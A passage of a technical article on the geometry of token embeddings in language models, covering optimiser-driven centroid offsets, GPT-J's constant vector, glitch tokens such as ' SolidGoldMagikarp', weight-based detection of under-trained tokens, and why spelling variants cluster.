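Kar's title refers to a separate effect. The imbalance between weakened pulls and amplified pushes also lowers the probability of each rare token relative to the rest of the vocabulary, and subtracting the centroid does not correct this. Kar calculated where the probability settles under RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, for a token that appears at regular intervals. Let κ be the interval between appearances divided by the memory of the second moment, both counted in steps. For long intervals, the model assigns the token a probability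 of κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)) times its true frequency, which is 77% for κ = 1 and 3% for κ = 10. The bias is even stronger when tokens appear at random intervals and κ is large. In the small language model, Adam with the short memory gave rare tokens about a fifteenth of their frequency on average, whereas a memory of 1,000 steps removed nearly all of the bias. Large models train on millions of tokens per step, so κ exceeds 1 only for extremely rare tokens.

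### Explanations from frequency and from attention

Two other accounts of anisotropy do not involve the optimiser. Bernas and colleagues trace it to token frequency and the shape of the data. They assume that within small neighbourhoods the vectors lie close to a smooth, curved surface. If a vector is a short distance t from a reference point on this surface, nearly all of the displacement runs along the surface, in the tangent directions. The part that points off the surface comes only from curvature and is of order t². The gradient of a weight matrix is a product of incoming vectors and error signals, so training adjusts the weights mostly along the tangent directions. The smaller t is, the more the adjustments favour these directions, and Bernas and colleagues argue that the adjustments reinforce themselves.

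Frequent tokens are supposed to make t small. To check this, Bernas and colleagues tracked token vectors across saved stages of training and measured how far each was from its average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In EuroBERT, which is trained to fill in masked words, the correlation was −0.2 in one model size and +0.1 in another.

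They then tested the gradients in ten models. They took a layer's activations from the first 30% of training, extracted the main directions in which they vary as a stand-in for the tangent directions, and compared these with an equal number of perpendicular directions. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610m, the main directions received 21 times as much gradient energy per dimension early in training and 2.3 times as much late in training. The main directions would tend to receive more gradient energy even without a curved surface, because the gradient matrix is built from the activations, which vary most in those directions. In a second test, removing the main directions usually made the gradients more isotropic than removing the perpendicular ones, though in a few late measurements it did not.

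Even if the account is right, it cannot explain why the cloud as a whole sits away from the origin. Bernas and colleagues subtract the mean from the activations before the analysis, and they measure anisotropy with a version of IsoScore, which ignores the position of the centroid. Their results might help explain why a cloud is wider in some directions than in others, which is one possible reason for the thick shells.

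The other proposed explanation is self-attention. Bernas and colleagues cite Godey and colleagues, who suggested in 2024 that anisotropy may be inherent to the attention mechanism and not just a consequence of the training objective. Machina and Mercer argued the opposite that year in *Anisotropy is not inherent to transformers*. They found that large Pythia models are more isotropic than comparable models, and attributed this to Pythia's separate input and output matrices.

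The optimiser experiments show that attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for an offset among the token vectors. Adam moves the centroid in Kar's single softmax layer, which has no attention, and the offset nearly vanishes in models that have ordinary attention layers but were trained with Coupled Adam. Attention may still create common directions among the vectors deeper in the network.

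### Six models on one scale

If the output side causes the offset, tied matrices should have larger offsets than the input matrices of untied models. Shravan's published figures for six recent models allow a rough check. The norm of a centroid depends on the scale of its matrix, so the last two columns add estimates of the relative offset (the square root of the average cosine) and the row length it implies. Both estimates assume that the rows of a matrix have similar lengths.

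| Model | Matrices | Norm of centroid | Average cosine | Relative offset | Implied row length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | tied | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | tied | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | tied | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | separate | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 98 |
| Qwen3-32B | separate | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | separate | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.5 |

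The centroid of gpt-oss-120b has a much larger norm than those of Gemma and SmolLM2. Relative to the length of each model's rows, though, it is about as far from the origin as Gemma's and only a third as far as SmolLM2's.

The three tied models have the three largest relative offsets, as the output-side explanation predicts. But the sample has only six models, and the difference between Gemma and gpt-oss is barely larger than the rounding error in the cosines. The tied models are also the three smallest, and smaller models had larger offsets in the experiments by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk. Gemma's offset is low, as is that of the larger Gemma model in Guha's sample, so tying does not guarantee a large offset. Kar's results suggest examining the optimiser and weight decay in such cases.

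Shravan attributes SmolLM2's high cosine to its small size and limited training, which would have left its tokens not differentiated enough. Limited training is an unlikely cause. A random starting matrix has an average cosine near zero, so a common direction has to develop during training, and in the 125-million-parameter runs it strengthened as training went on. SmolLM2 is a tied model of almost the same size, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Its relative offset of 0.67 is within the range that ordinary Adam produced in those runs.

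### GPT-J's constant vector

GPT-J does not fit this pattern. Its input and output matrices are separate, and mwatkins measured the offset of 1.718 in the input matrix. The average token norm is about 2, so the relative offset is about 0.86, larger than for any model in the table.

The softmax derivation does not apply to an untied input matrix. An input vector receives a gradient only from positions where its token occurs, and this gradient depends on how the layers above use the vector. The gradients of different tokens need not add up to zero, so even SGD could move the centroid. But most tokens are absent from most batches, so the gradient does not push the whole vocabulary at every step. Lopardo and colleagues found that OLMo's untied input vectors kept nearly their initial lengths, and Qwen and DeepSeek have small offsets. These results suggest that input matrices usually drift little,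 so GPT-J's offset needs a separate explanation.

One possible cause is the constant vector that Xiao noticed in the original code. *jax-sharded-transformer* (kingoflolz, 2021), an early prototype that one of GPT-J's authors posted in March 2021, shows how the vector would get there. The short program represents each token as a list of zeros with a single one and passes that list through a linear layer, rather than looking up a row in a table. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then adds a bias, a learned vector that is the same for every input. The software library includes the bias by default, and the prototype does not switch it off. Every token therefore enters the network as its own row of the matrix plus the same vector b. The prototype also has a separate output layer, so b is not a by-product of tying.

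A prototype is not the released model, but the parameter count on the released model's card, *GPT-J 6B*, is evidence for the same conclusion. The card lists 6,053,381,344 parameters. The Hugging Face version, which has no embedding bias, has 6,050,882,784 when each weight is counted once. The difference is exactly 610 vectors of 4,096 numbers.

The prototype's design can account for all 610. It splits the model into shards, which run on separate processors and each keep their own copy of certain vectors. If the released model works the same way, each of its 28 layers has three of these vectors and the final normalisation has two, making 86 altogether. With eight shards, there are seven surplus copies of each, or 602. The remaining eight are copies of an embedding bias, one per shard. Without the bias, no number of shards would give 610, because 610 is not a multiple of 86.

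The last step is an inference, which checking the conversion code would confirm or refute. The Hugging Face version has no place for a separate bias, so whoever converted the model must have either added b to every row of the matrix or dropped it. Dropping it would have changed the input to the first layer for every token. Adding it would have preserved the model's behaviour exactly and given all 50,257 rows a common offset, which is what mwatkins found.

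A bias can also grow in a way that a row of the table cannot, because it receives a gradient from every position of every batch, whereas a row is adjusted only when its token occurs. Unlike a common shift in an untied output matrix, the bias does not cancel out. If this explanation is right, GPT-J adds the same vector to the residual stream at every position of every text, and that vector is 1.7 times as long as the part that distinguishes one token from another.

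## Rare and unused tokens at the centre and the edges

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins (who posts as mwatkins) found the inliers at the centre of GPT-J's cloud in early 2023, before anyone had measured its shells. They were developing an automatic search for prompts that make a model produce a chosen word. The search relies on related tokens having nearby vectors, and they examined this in GPT-2 and GPT-J with k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means starts with k arbitrary centres, assigns each token to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

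Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found that many of the clusters contained words with related meanings. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest to its centre, but the results made no sense. The same few strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and various control characters. These tokens usually did not belong to the cluster whose centre they were closest to.

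Geometry explains both observations. Suppose that every token in a cluster is at distance 1 from the vocabulary centroid, and that the cluster's centre is at distance c from that centroid. The mean squared distance of the members from their own centre is then 1 − c². A token at the vocabulary centroid is at distance c from the cluster's centre, so it is closer than a typical member whenever c² is below 1/2. In a large cluster, c² is nearly the average cosine between members, measured from the vocabulary centroid. Typical members are therefore closer to their centre than the inliers are only when the cluster's tokens are very similar. But k-means assigns each inlier to just one cluster, so it is a non-member of all the others.

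Rumbelow and Watkins found that many of the strange tokens were among the tokens closest to the centroid. They had first guessed, wrongly, that the strange tokens had the smallest norms. In GPT-J, the 28 closest tokens lie between 0.0618 and 0.0642 from the centroid, with " SolidGoldMagikarp" at 0.0628. After a small gap, the distances rise steadily, from 0.068 for " davidjl" to 0.145 for "reportprint", the last of the 50 tokens on their list.

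### What the tokens do and where they come from

When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it output "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and stalled on most of the other strange tokens. The responses from davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, included claims that it couldn't hear, spellings of unrelated words, other strange tokens, and insults. For " guiActiveUn", it produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token and should give the same answer every time. Rumbelow and Watkins suspect that the top scores were so close that tiny rounding errors determined which token was picked.

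They then ran the repetition test on all 50,257 tokens. After several rounds, 374 tokens remained, which they divided into 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused" ones. The "merely confused" tokens are mostly word fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". They later extended the "truly weird" group to 141 tokens, which other researchers still use as the standard list of GPT-2's glitch tokens.

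The origins of these strings may explain why they are rare in the model's training text. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" looks like part of a shop's database and " RandomRedditorWithNo" like a username on the forum Reddit. Several of the names belong to prolific members of a community there that tries to count to infinity. A string only has to be frequent in the text used to build the tokeniser to become a token, and thousands of posts by the same user are enough. If the developers then leave such pages out of the model's training text, the token remains in the vocabulary but the model is hardly ever trained on it.

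Byte-pair encoding also leaves behind fragments of longer tokens. To build " TheNitromeFan", the tokeniser first creates " TheNitrome", which then goes unused unless the shorter string also occurs on its own. The sample used to train the tokeniser of StarCoder2, a model for program code, is public. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several of the tokeniser's long tokens to a single document in that sample, a demonstration of long variable names.

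GPT-2's training text is not public, but OpenWebText is a public imitation of it. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) counted GPT-2's tokens in 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText. Many of the 141 glitch tokens never occurred.

Comparisons between models that share a tokeniser but were trained on different text are stronger evidence. Land and Bartolo tested the 2% most suspicious tokens of each model with prompts that make an ordinary token almost certain to appear next, and counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. Pythia was trained on the same collection of text as its tokeniser, and only 14 of its 993 candidates were under-trained. OLMo uses the same tokeniser but was trained on different text, and 178 of its 993 candidates were under-trained. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL also share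 a vocabulary, but GPT-J has 200 confirmed under-trained tokens and GPT-2 XL has only 67. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

Not every token that causes errors is under-trained, however. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition, counting any token that the model fails to repeat, spell or count the letters in as a glitch token. By this definition, 17% of the vocabulary of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 12% of that of Qwen3.8-27B are glitch tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary as under-trained. Most of the additional tokens probably qualify more because spelling and counting are difficult than because of where their vectors lie.

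Tang and colleagues also showed that the fault usually lies with the token rather than the text it stands for. They replaced each glitch token with a sequence of other tokens for the same characters, chosen by trial and error, without changing the model. This repaired an average of 85% of the glitch tokens across ten models.

### What training does to an unseen row

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that their tokens had played little part in training, but had no good argument for why this would place the tokens near the centroid. The answer depends on the matrix.

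In an untied input matrix, the row of a token that never occurs receives no gradient at all, because the model never looks it up. Adam then leaves it alone too, since an average of zeros is zero. The only force on the row is weight decay, if the developers apply it. With learning rate η_t at step t and decay strength λ, each step multiplies the row by 1 − η_t λ, so after training it is approximately

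e(end) = e(start) · exp(−λ Σ η_t)

For example, with λ = 0.1, an average learning rate of 0.0001 and 200,000 steps, the exponent is −2, so the row shrinks to 14% of its initial length but keeps its random direction.

Developers handle weight decay differently. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so the rows of unseen tokens kept their initial length, and Land and Bartolo could not recognise them by their norm. Version 1.7 applies decay to the whole matrix, and the rows of unseen tokens are close to zero. In Pythia, decay affects only the weights that the model uses in a given step, so the rows of unseen tokens don't shrink.

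The Qwen models' embedding matrices have 243 rows that belong to no token and exist only to round up the matrix size. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured a median norm of 0.228 for these rows in Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. The 99th percentile for the unused rows is 0.233, which matches the formula for random Gaussian vectors with 5,120 entries. These rows therefore form a shell as thin as high-dimensional probability predicts, unlike the vocabulary as a whole.

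In an output matrix, by contrast, the common enemy effect keeps pushing a token that is never correct away from the final vector h. Two unseen tokens with equal probabilities receive the same push, so their shared movement gradually outweighs the random difference in their starting points. Plain gradient descent moves the vectors more slowly as the tokens' probability falls, but Adam amplifies the pushes on rare tokens, as Kar showed. Land and Bartolo therefore expect the output vectors of unseen tokens to share a direction that gives them strongly negative scores whatever the text.

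MiniCPM5-2B may contain a pure case of this. Zhang and colleagues found that its 478 reserved tokens all have the same output vector, with a norm of 0.385, and that their input vectors are exactly zero. If tokens start with equal output vectors and are never the correct next token, these pushes would keep their vectors equal. However, the developers could also have overwritten these vectors after training.

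When a model uses a single tied matrix for input and output embeddings, only the output side determines the vector of a token that never occurs in training. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's first post made this point about GPT-2. By this account, the token's embedding looks strange because training has shaped it as an output vector that keeps the token's score low. When the token does appear in a prompt, the later layers receive this vector as an input, which training has not prepared them to handle. The commenter also believed that GPT-3 had separate matrices and concluded that the clustering results would not carry over to it.

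Nobody outside OpenAI can check this for GPT-3, but GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokeniser and has separate input and output matrices, also has glitch tokens at the centre of its input matrix. The commenter was therefore right about the mechanism in GPT-2, but the pattern can occur without tying.

### Did the tokens stay where they started?

In the follow-up post *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) suggested that most glitch tokens remain very close to their initial positions. They also published distances from the centroid for three models and the results of a repetition test in which each prompt contained three solved examples.

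| Model | Smallest distance | Average distance | Largest distance | Glitch tokens repeated | English words repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.53 | 3.39 | 5.57 | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.10 | 1.84 | 3.34 | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 |

We can test the suggestion against these distances. A random starting vector is nearly perpendicular to the line from the origin to the centroid μ. If the vector has length r and never moves, its final distance from the centroid is about √(‖μ‖² + r²), which cannot be noticeably less than ‖μ‖ for any r.

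For GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.518 between the token vectors and their mean. Multiplying this by Luisto's average norm of 3.96 puts the centroid about 2.05 from the origin. The glitch tokens near the centre are only 1.53 from the centroid, so they must have moved. The output-side explanation predicts this, because the pushes that shift the whole cloud also act on tokens that never occur.

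The discrepancy is far larger in GPT-J. Its centroid is 1.718 from the origin, but its glitch tokens are 0.063 from the centroid. If they had stayed near a random starting point around zero, they would be at least 27 times as far from the centroid. GPT-J's input matrix is untied, so output-side updates could not have moved them there either.

The contradiction disappears if the published rows include the constant vector b, which GPT-J's original code probably added to every token. Unseen tokens whose learned rows stayed tiny would then lie almost exactly at b, and so would the centroid if the other learned rows average to roughly zero. The suggestion would then be correct for the learned rows but not for the published vectors.

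The distances of the 28 closest tokens from the centroid fit this explanation, since their spread is about 0.0005, as narrow as one would expect from leftover random numbers in 4,096 dimensions. These tokens also seem to surround a point slightly away from the centroid. If they surrounded the centroid itself, the leftovers would have length 0.063 and any two independent ones would be 0.089 apart, but the closest pair in mwatkins's sample of 10 million pairs was 0.043 apart. That pair was probably from this group, because a sample of that size should contain about three such pairs. The distances of 0.063 and 0.043 together imply leftovers of length 0.030 around a point 0.055 from the centroid. The point would be b, and the gap of 0.055 would be the average of all the learned rows. The 143 rows of GPT-J that correspond to no text could confirm this, because they should lie around the same point,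 but Rumbelow and Watkins removed them from their lists.

In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, the 20 tokens farthest from the centroid include "rawdownload", " TheNitrome" and many control characters, while the nearest are very common tokens such as " It", " That" and the full stop. The 20 distances lie between 3.321 and 3.340, so these tokens again form a tight group, this time at the edge. Both GPT-2 models are tied and come from the same developer, so neither tying nor the tokeniser can account for the difference. The output-side explanation predicts that unseen tokens end up together, but not how far they are pushed compared with the rest of the vocabulary. A difference in learning rate, decay or length of training might be enough to put them at either the centre or the edge. Rumbelow and Watkins pointed out that saved stages of GPT-2's training would show this.

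GPT-2 small has glitch tokens both near the centre of its embedding space and far from it. "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity", "natureconservancy" and "isSpecialOrderable" are among the 20 tokens farthest from the centre, at distances of 5.0 to 5.4. Word endings such as "enegger", "theless" and "terday" are also in this region. They are very unlikely except in one context, where they are nearly certain. A long output vector suits such tokens because it can produce both very low and very high scores. The shop-database strings may have occurred in a few documents, always in the same order, which would make them more like "enegger" than like tokens that never occurred.

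In GPT-2 small, the final layer normalisation adds a learned vector b to its output, so each token's score contains a fixed part, e_i · b, that does not depend on the text. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this part tends to be more negative for tokens with longer vectors. Many of the longest vectors belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens, although some glitch tokens have short ones. The tokens near the centroid are among those with short vectors, since by the triangle inequality their norms are at most 2.05 + 1.53 = 3.58, below the average of 3.96. "Rare tokens have long vectors" is therefore a reasonable summary of GPT-2 small, but it is wrong for the tokens that started the investigation.

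### The Interior Conjecture

A glitch token's position in the middle of the cloud may itself prevent the model from producing it. Shortly after the discovery, a forum user proposed the Interior Conjecture, which is that unspeakable tokens lie inside the convex hull of the other tokens. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. In three dimensions, it is the solid enclosed by a skin stretched tightly around the points.

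The consequence is easy to prove. Suppose the output vector of token 0 is a weighted average of the others,

u_0 = a_1 u_1 + … + a_n u_n

where no weight a_i is negative and the weights add up to 1. For any final vector h, the score of token 0 is

h · u_0 = a_1 (h · u_1) + … + a_n (h · u_n)

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so some other token always scores at least as high as token 0. Token 0 can tie for first place only if all the tokens with positive weights have the same score. At temperature 0, the model will therefore practically never produce it, whatever the layers in between compute.

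The proof assumes that a token's score is just the dot product. If the model adds a separate bias to each token's score, a large enough bias can give an interior token the highest score. GPT-J has such biases in its final layer, as Land and Bartolo note, so the proof does not strictly apply to it.

Checking whether a point lies inside the hull of 50,000 others is cumbersome in 4,096 dimensions, so the same forum user tried a shortcut on GPT-J. A token inside the hull cannot have the highest dot product with any vector, so the user drew 3 million random vectors and recorded which token scored highest for each. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never scored highest, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 85 of the 133 original glitch tokens. In a control run with random token vectors, every token scored highest at least 16 times.

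Distance from the centroid predicts much the same result without a hull, so this is weaker support than it looks. Adding the same vector to all tokens does not change the winner, so only their displacements from the centroid matter. If h is a random vector of length 1, the score of a token at distance r from the centroid varies around the centroid's score with a standard deviation of r/64. In a Gaussian cloud like GPT-J's, the best of 50,257 tokens typically scores 0.067 above the centroid. A token at a distance of 0.063 cannot reach that score even if h points straight at it. In 3 million attempts, a token at 0.8 should win less than once, and one at 1.31, the largest distance in GPT-J, about 1,700 times. The most frequent winner in the test won 1,760 times.

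The test therefore mostly sorts tokens by their distance from the centroid, and a token can lie outside the hull and still never win. For example, 72 of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary (digits, letters and common punctuation marks) never won, although GPT-J can readily output them.

The test also seems to have used the wrong matrix, because its frequent winners included "gif" and "kids", which are among the most distant tokens in Rumbelow and Watkins's list for GPT-J's input vectors. GPT-J computes its scores with a separate output matrix, so the position of a token's input vector cannot stop the model from producing that token. For a single token, a linear program (a routine optimisation problem) run on the output matrix could settle the question by looking for suitable weights a_i.

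GPT-2's matrix is tied, so the conjecture makes a direct prediction there, and the prediction is false for at least one glitch token in GPT-2 XL, "rawdownload". This token, f, is the furthest from the centroid μ, and its displacement is h = u_f − μ. The dot product of h with any other token's displacement is at most the product of the two lengths, which cannot exceed ‖h‖² because no token is further from the centroid. The dot product of h with itself is exactly ‖h‖², so f has the highest score when tokens are scored against h, and a token that can have the highest score alone is not inside the hull. Yet the model still failed to repeat about half of the glitch tokens, so a token does not have to be inside the hull for the failures to occur.

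A simpler test on GPT-2 points to another reason. To repeat a token, a model with a tied matrix could copy the token's vector from the prompt to the output, setting h equal to u_i. This works for most tokens, because u_i · u_i is larger than the dot product of u_i with any other token's vector. But for some tokens, many of them unprintable characters, another token's vector extends further in the direction of u_i and gets a higher score. Copying then always produces the same wrong token, much as ChatGPT always answered "distribute". A token can fail this test without being inside the hull, since a different h might still select it.

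An untied model such as GPT-J can't rely on copying. It has to learn from examples which output vector belongs to which input vector, and an unseen token has no examples. A commenter on the second post expected this to make repetition harder for GPT-J. GPT-J repeated all the ordinary words but only 20% of the glitch tokens, which is compatible with that expectation. However, GPT-2 small did no better on the glitch tokens.

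### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Rumbelow and Watkins found their tokens by accident and sorted them by hand. In 2024, Land and Bartolo used the geometry to automate the search. For untied models, they rank tokens by the norm of the input vector and treat those with the smallest norms as candidates. For tied models, they average the vectors of a few tokens known to be unused, such as bytes that never occur in valid text, and look for other tokens that point in the same direction. They then test the top 2% with the prompts described above to confirm or rule out each one.

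They could check the method on OLMo because its training text is public. The scores tracked the tokens' counts in that text across ten orders of magnitude. When they ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed. The ranking had selected 993 tokens, including 175 of those 191, so the search missed about 8% of the failures.

The method works on GPT-J despite the offset. An inlier has a norm of about 1.72 instead of nearly zero, but ordinary tokens average 1.99, so the inliers still come first in the ranking. The method would fail in a model with an untied matrix, large initial vectors and no weight decay, where the rows for unseen tokens are not necessarily shorter than the rest.

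In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the same signal to estimate how much training the 256 single-byte tokens had received in four recent open models whose training text is secret. These tokens are a fallback for characters that have no token of their own. Zhang's team measured token frequencies in 540 megabytes of public text, plotted the norms of ordinary tokens against those frequencies, and found where the byte tokens fell on the curve.

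Thirteen byte values cannot occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. In all four models, these were the only 13 of the 128 non-ASCII bytes with norms far below those of the trained tokens, and in most cases their norms were indistinguishable from those of the unused rows. Three other bytes were absent from the public sample but can occur in rare characters, and their norms were in the trained range. The matrix therefore shows whether a token ever appeared in training, even if the token is missing from a sample of several hundred megabytes.

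The norm is a much less reliable guide to how often a token appears. In Qwen3.8-27B, the median norm rises from 0.78 for the rarest tokens to 1.11 for tokens that make up about one in 6,000, then falls to 1.05 for the most frequent. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the peak comes at one in 180,000. Beyond the peak, the same norm therefore corresponds to two different frequencies. The frequency estimates for the bytes were within 12% of the public counts in one model and within a factor of 4 in another, but about 50 to 60 times too low in the other two.

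### Long vectors for rare tokens in gpt-oss

The difference between rare and unused tokens is clearest in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. About 936 rows of their input matrix have norms close to 2, compared with about 98 for a typical row by the estimate above. These rows belong to reserved tokens, a few stray byte sequences and the bytes F5 to FF, which are 11 of the 13 bytes that can't occur in valid UTF-8.

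Many other glitch tokens in gpt-oss have unusually long vectors. The non-English tokens with the largest norms, between about 195 and 214, include advertising phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites and fragments of Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. These vectors are also far from the centroid, because the centroid is only 22 from the origin. This is the reverse of GPT-J, where " SolidGoldMagikarp" and its relatives are at the centre.

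The unused rows, however, are inliers in both models. In gpt-oss, the 936 unused rows have length 2 and are between 20 and 24 from the centroid, whereas a typical token is about 96 from it. They lie near the origin because gpt-oss adds no constant vector to its tokens, and near the centroid because the centroid is itself close to the origin compared with other distances in this matrix.

The usual explanation for the short rows is that their tokens never occurred in training and weight decay shrank the rows. This assumes that the model has separate input and output matrices and that decay acts on rows without a gradient. The matrices are separate, but the decay remains an assumption. Another objection is that many influences affect a row's norm. A norm of 2 in 2,880 dimensions corresponds to entries of about 0.037, which is less than twice the 0.02 that GPT-2 used for its random initialization,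 so the rows could be starting values that never shrank. Under either explanation, the rows received no useful training. Some have hoped to use them to work out how many steps training took, but that would require OpenAI to publish the starting values and the decay rate.

The long vectors are harder to explain by under-training alone. If the advertising phrases had never occurred in the training data, they would have the same short vectors as the reserved tokens. Their extra length must come from gradients, so the model must have seen them. The behaviour of GPT-5, which uses the same tokeniser, partly supports this. When asked to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word for "people", so the token evidently carried a rough meaning but not its spelling.

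A larger test covered 50 of the Chinese tokens with the longest vectors. Three versions of GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models each had four attempts to name a token's language and translate it. All five models recognised the name of a nationalist website every time. They failed in all 20 attempts on a lottery phrase with a norm of 207.7 but succeeded almost every time on another phrase with nearly the same norm, 212.4, so the norm does not distinguish the phrases they recognise from those they don't. The success rate had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the number of search results on the code-sharing site GitHub, which suggests that the recognised phrases were more common in the training text.

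Adam could explain how a rare token gets a long vector. If a token has been absent for long enough, Adam's running averages of its gradient and squared gradient both fade to zero. With common settings (memories of about 10 and 1,000 steps respectively), a single new appearance then eventually moves every entry of the token's row by about 32 times the learning rate, however small the gradient was. An advertising phrase appears in near-identical pages, so each appearance pushes its row in much the same direction, whereas a frequent token appears in many contexts whose gradients partly cancel. This is a conjecture, since OpenAI has not said which optimiser it used for gpt-oss, but training a small model on text with a few planted phrases could test it.

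Very common words have long vectors as well. Among English tokens, " accordingly" has the longest, at 246.7, and " code" and "The" exceed 230. Many of the longest vectors belong to words typical of reasoning about code. One proposal is that a final stage of training on such tasks lengthened these vectors while all others decayed slightly. A norm above 200 in gpt-oss can therefore belong to one of the best-trained tokens or to one the model cannot repeat.

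## Why spelling variants cluster and months form circles

A token's distance from the centroid depends largely on how often training moved it and by what rule, while its nearest neighbors depend more on what the text is about. A theory based on how often words occur near each other explains much of this local order, including the clusters of spelling variants, the circle of months, the curve of years, and the fact that a simple formula can estimate a place's latitude and longitude from its vector.

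### The neighbours of "run"

Shravan looked up the nearest neighbours of 20 English words in the input matrices of six models, from SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. The words formed four families of five. One was "run", "runs", "running", "runner" and "ran", two were built around "compute" and "magnet", and the last contained nouns ending in -tion, such as "nation". He subtracted the centroid, computed the cosine between each word's vector and every row of the matrix, and kept the five closest tokens. If a tokeniser split a word, he averaged the vectors of its pieces.

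To score a list of neighbours, he stripped spaces and outer punctuation from each token and ignored case, so that " Run", "RUN" and ".run" all became "run". The score is the share of neighbours that still differ from the original word. If the neighbours of "run" were " run", "Run", ".run", "running" and "walk", the score would be 2/5. A random matrix scores about 1 because few tokens in a large vocabulary are variants of any given word.

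The six models averaged 0.54, so nearly half of all neighbours were spelling variants of the same word. Two families inflate the average. Several "magnet" words consist of more than one token and share the piece " magnet", which makes them neighbours regardless of training. The "compute" family has the same problem to a lesser degree. For the other two families, the average was 0.32, so about two thirds of the neighbours were spelling variants. In DeepSeek-V3, the five tokens nearest to "run" were all spelling variants, and "running", "runner" and "ran" were not among them.

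The scores range from 0.45 for Gemma to 0.65 for DeepSeek. Tying seems to matter little, since the three tied models average 0.52 and the three untied ones 0.56.

Twenty hand-picked words are a small sample, and only ten of them are free of the splitting problem. The cut-off at five neighbours also affects the result, because if a vocabulary contains six variants of "run", they can fill the whole list even if "running" comes seventh. Shravan also trained a small GPT-2-style model and tested 48 words with ten neighbours each, which gave a score of 0.90. The list for "nation" began with two variants, followed by "world" and "population". A word with only two variants in the vocabulary cannot score below 0.8 on a list of ten, so the two figures are not comparable. The probe is good evidence that variants tend to come first, but the exact percentages depend on the set-up.

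### From shared contexts to nearby vectors

A GPT model has to learn from the text that "run" and "Run" are related, because their token numbers don't show it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed theory of how this could happen. Its theorems are about word-embedding models such as word2vec, which are much simpler than GPT models. Word2vec has no layers and learns one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other.

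Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j. For unrelated words, P_ij equals P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures the departure from this:

M_ij = 2 (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

An entry is 0 for unrelated words, 1 for words that occur together three times as often as expected by chance, and −1 for words that occur together a third as often as expected by chance. Every entry lies between −2 and 2.

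Karkada and others showed in 2025 that training word2vec roughly amounts to choosing vectors whose dot products match the entries of M as closely as possible. The best choice uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list φ of numbers, one per word, that M only rescales, so that M φ = λ φ, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. In a model with d dimensions, the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues supply the coordinates, and word i has the coordinate √λ · φ(i) along each.

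Spelling variants are the simplest case. Suppose "run" and "Run" occurred in exactly the same contexts. Their rows in M would then be identical. Written out for word i, the eigenvector equation is

φ(i) = (1/λ) · (M_i1 φ(1) + M_i2 φ(2) + …)

so two words with identical rows have the same entry in every eigenvector, and therefore the same vector. The cosine between them would be 1, whatever their spelling.

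Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, created this situation in a GPT-2-style transformer. They gave each of about 16,000 tokens a twin and chose between the two with equal probability at every occurrence in the training text. The twins started at unrelated random positions. After training on 1.2 billion tokens, their input vectors had an average cosine of about 0.8, and frequent twins were closer than rare ones, which had received fewer updates. A word2vec model trained on the same text aligned the twins even more closely. The transformer's parameter count implies separate input and output matrices, so weight tying did not produce the alignment.

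Real variants do not have identical contexts. The token "he" without a space can be part of "breathe", whereas " he" is usually the pronoun. Pairs that differ only in a space, a capital letter or a plural -s had an average cosine of about 0.4 in the same kind of model. This is far above the 0.036 typical of random vectors in 768 dimensions, but only half the value for the twins. Merging such pairs into single tokens worsened the model's predictions about as much as removing 5 to 10% of the training text, so the differences between variants help prediction.

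Shared contexts are therefore enough to produce clusters of spelling variants, and differences in context can explain why real clusters are looser than artificial ones. Token vectors also contain some information about letters, such as a token's first letter, but the clusters do not depend on it.

### Twelve months on a circle

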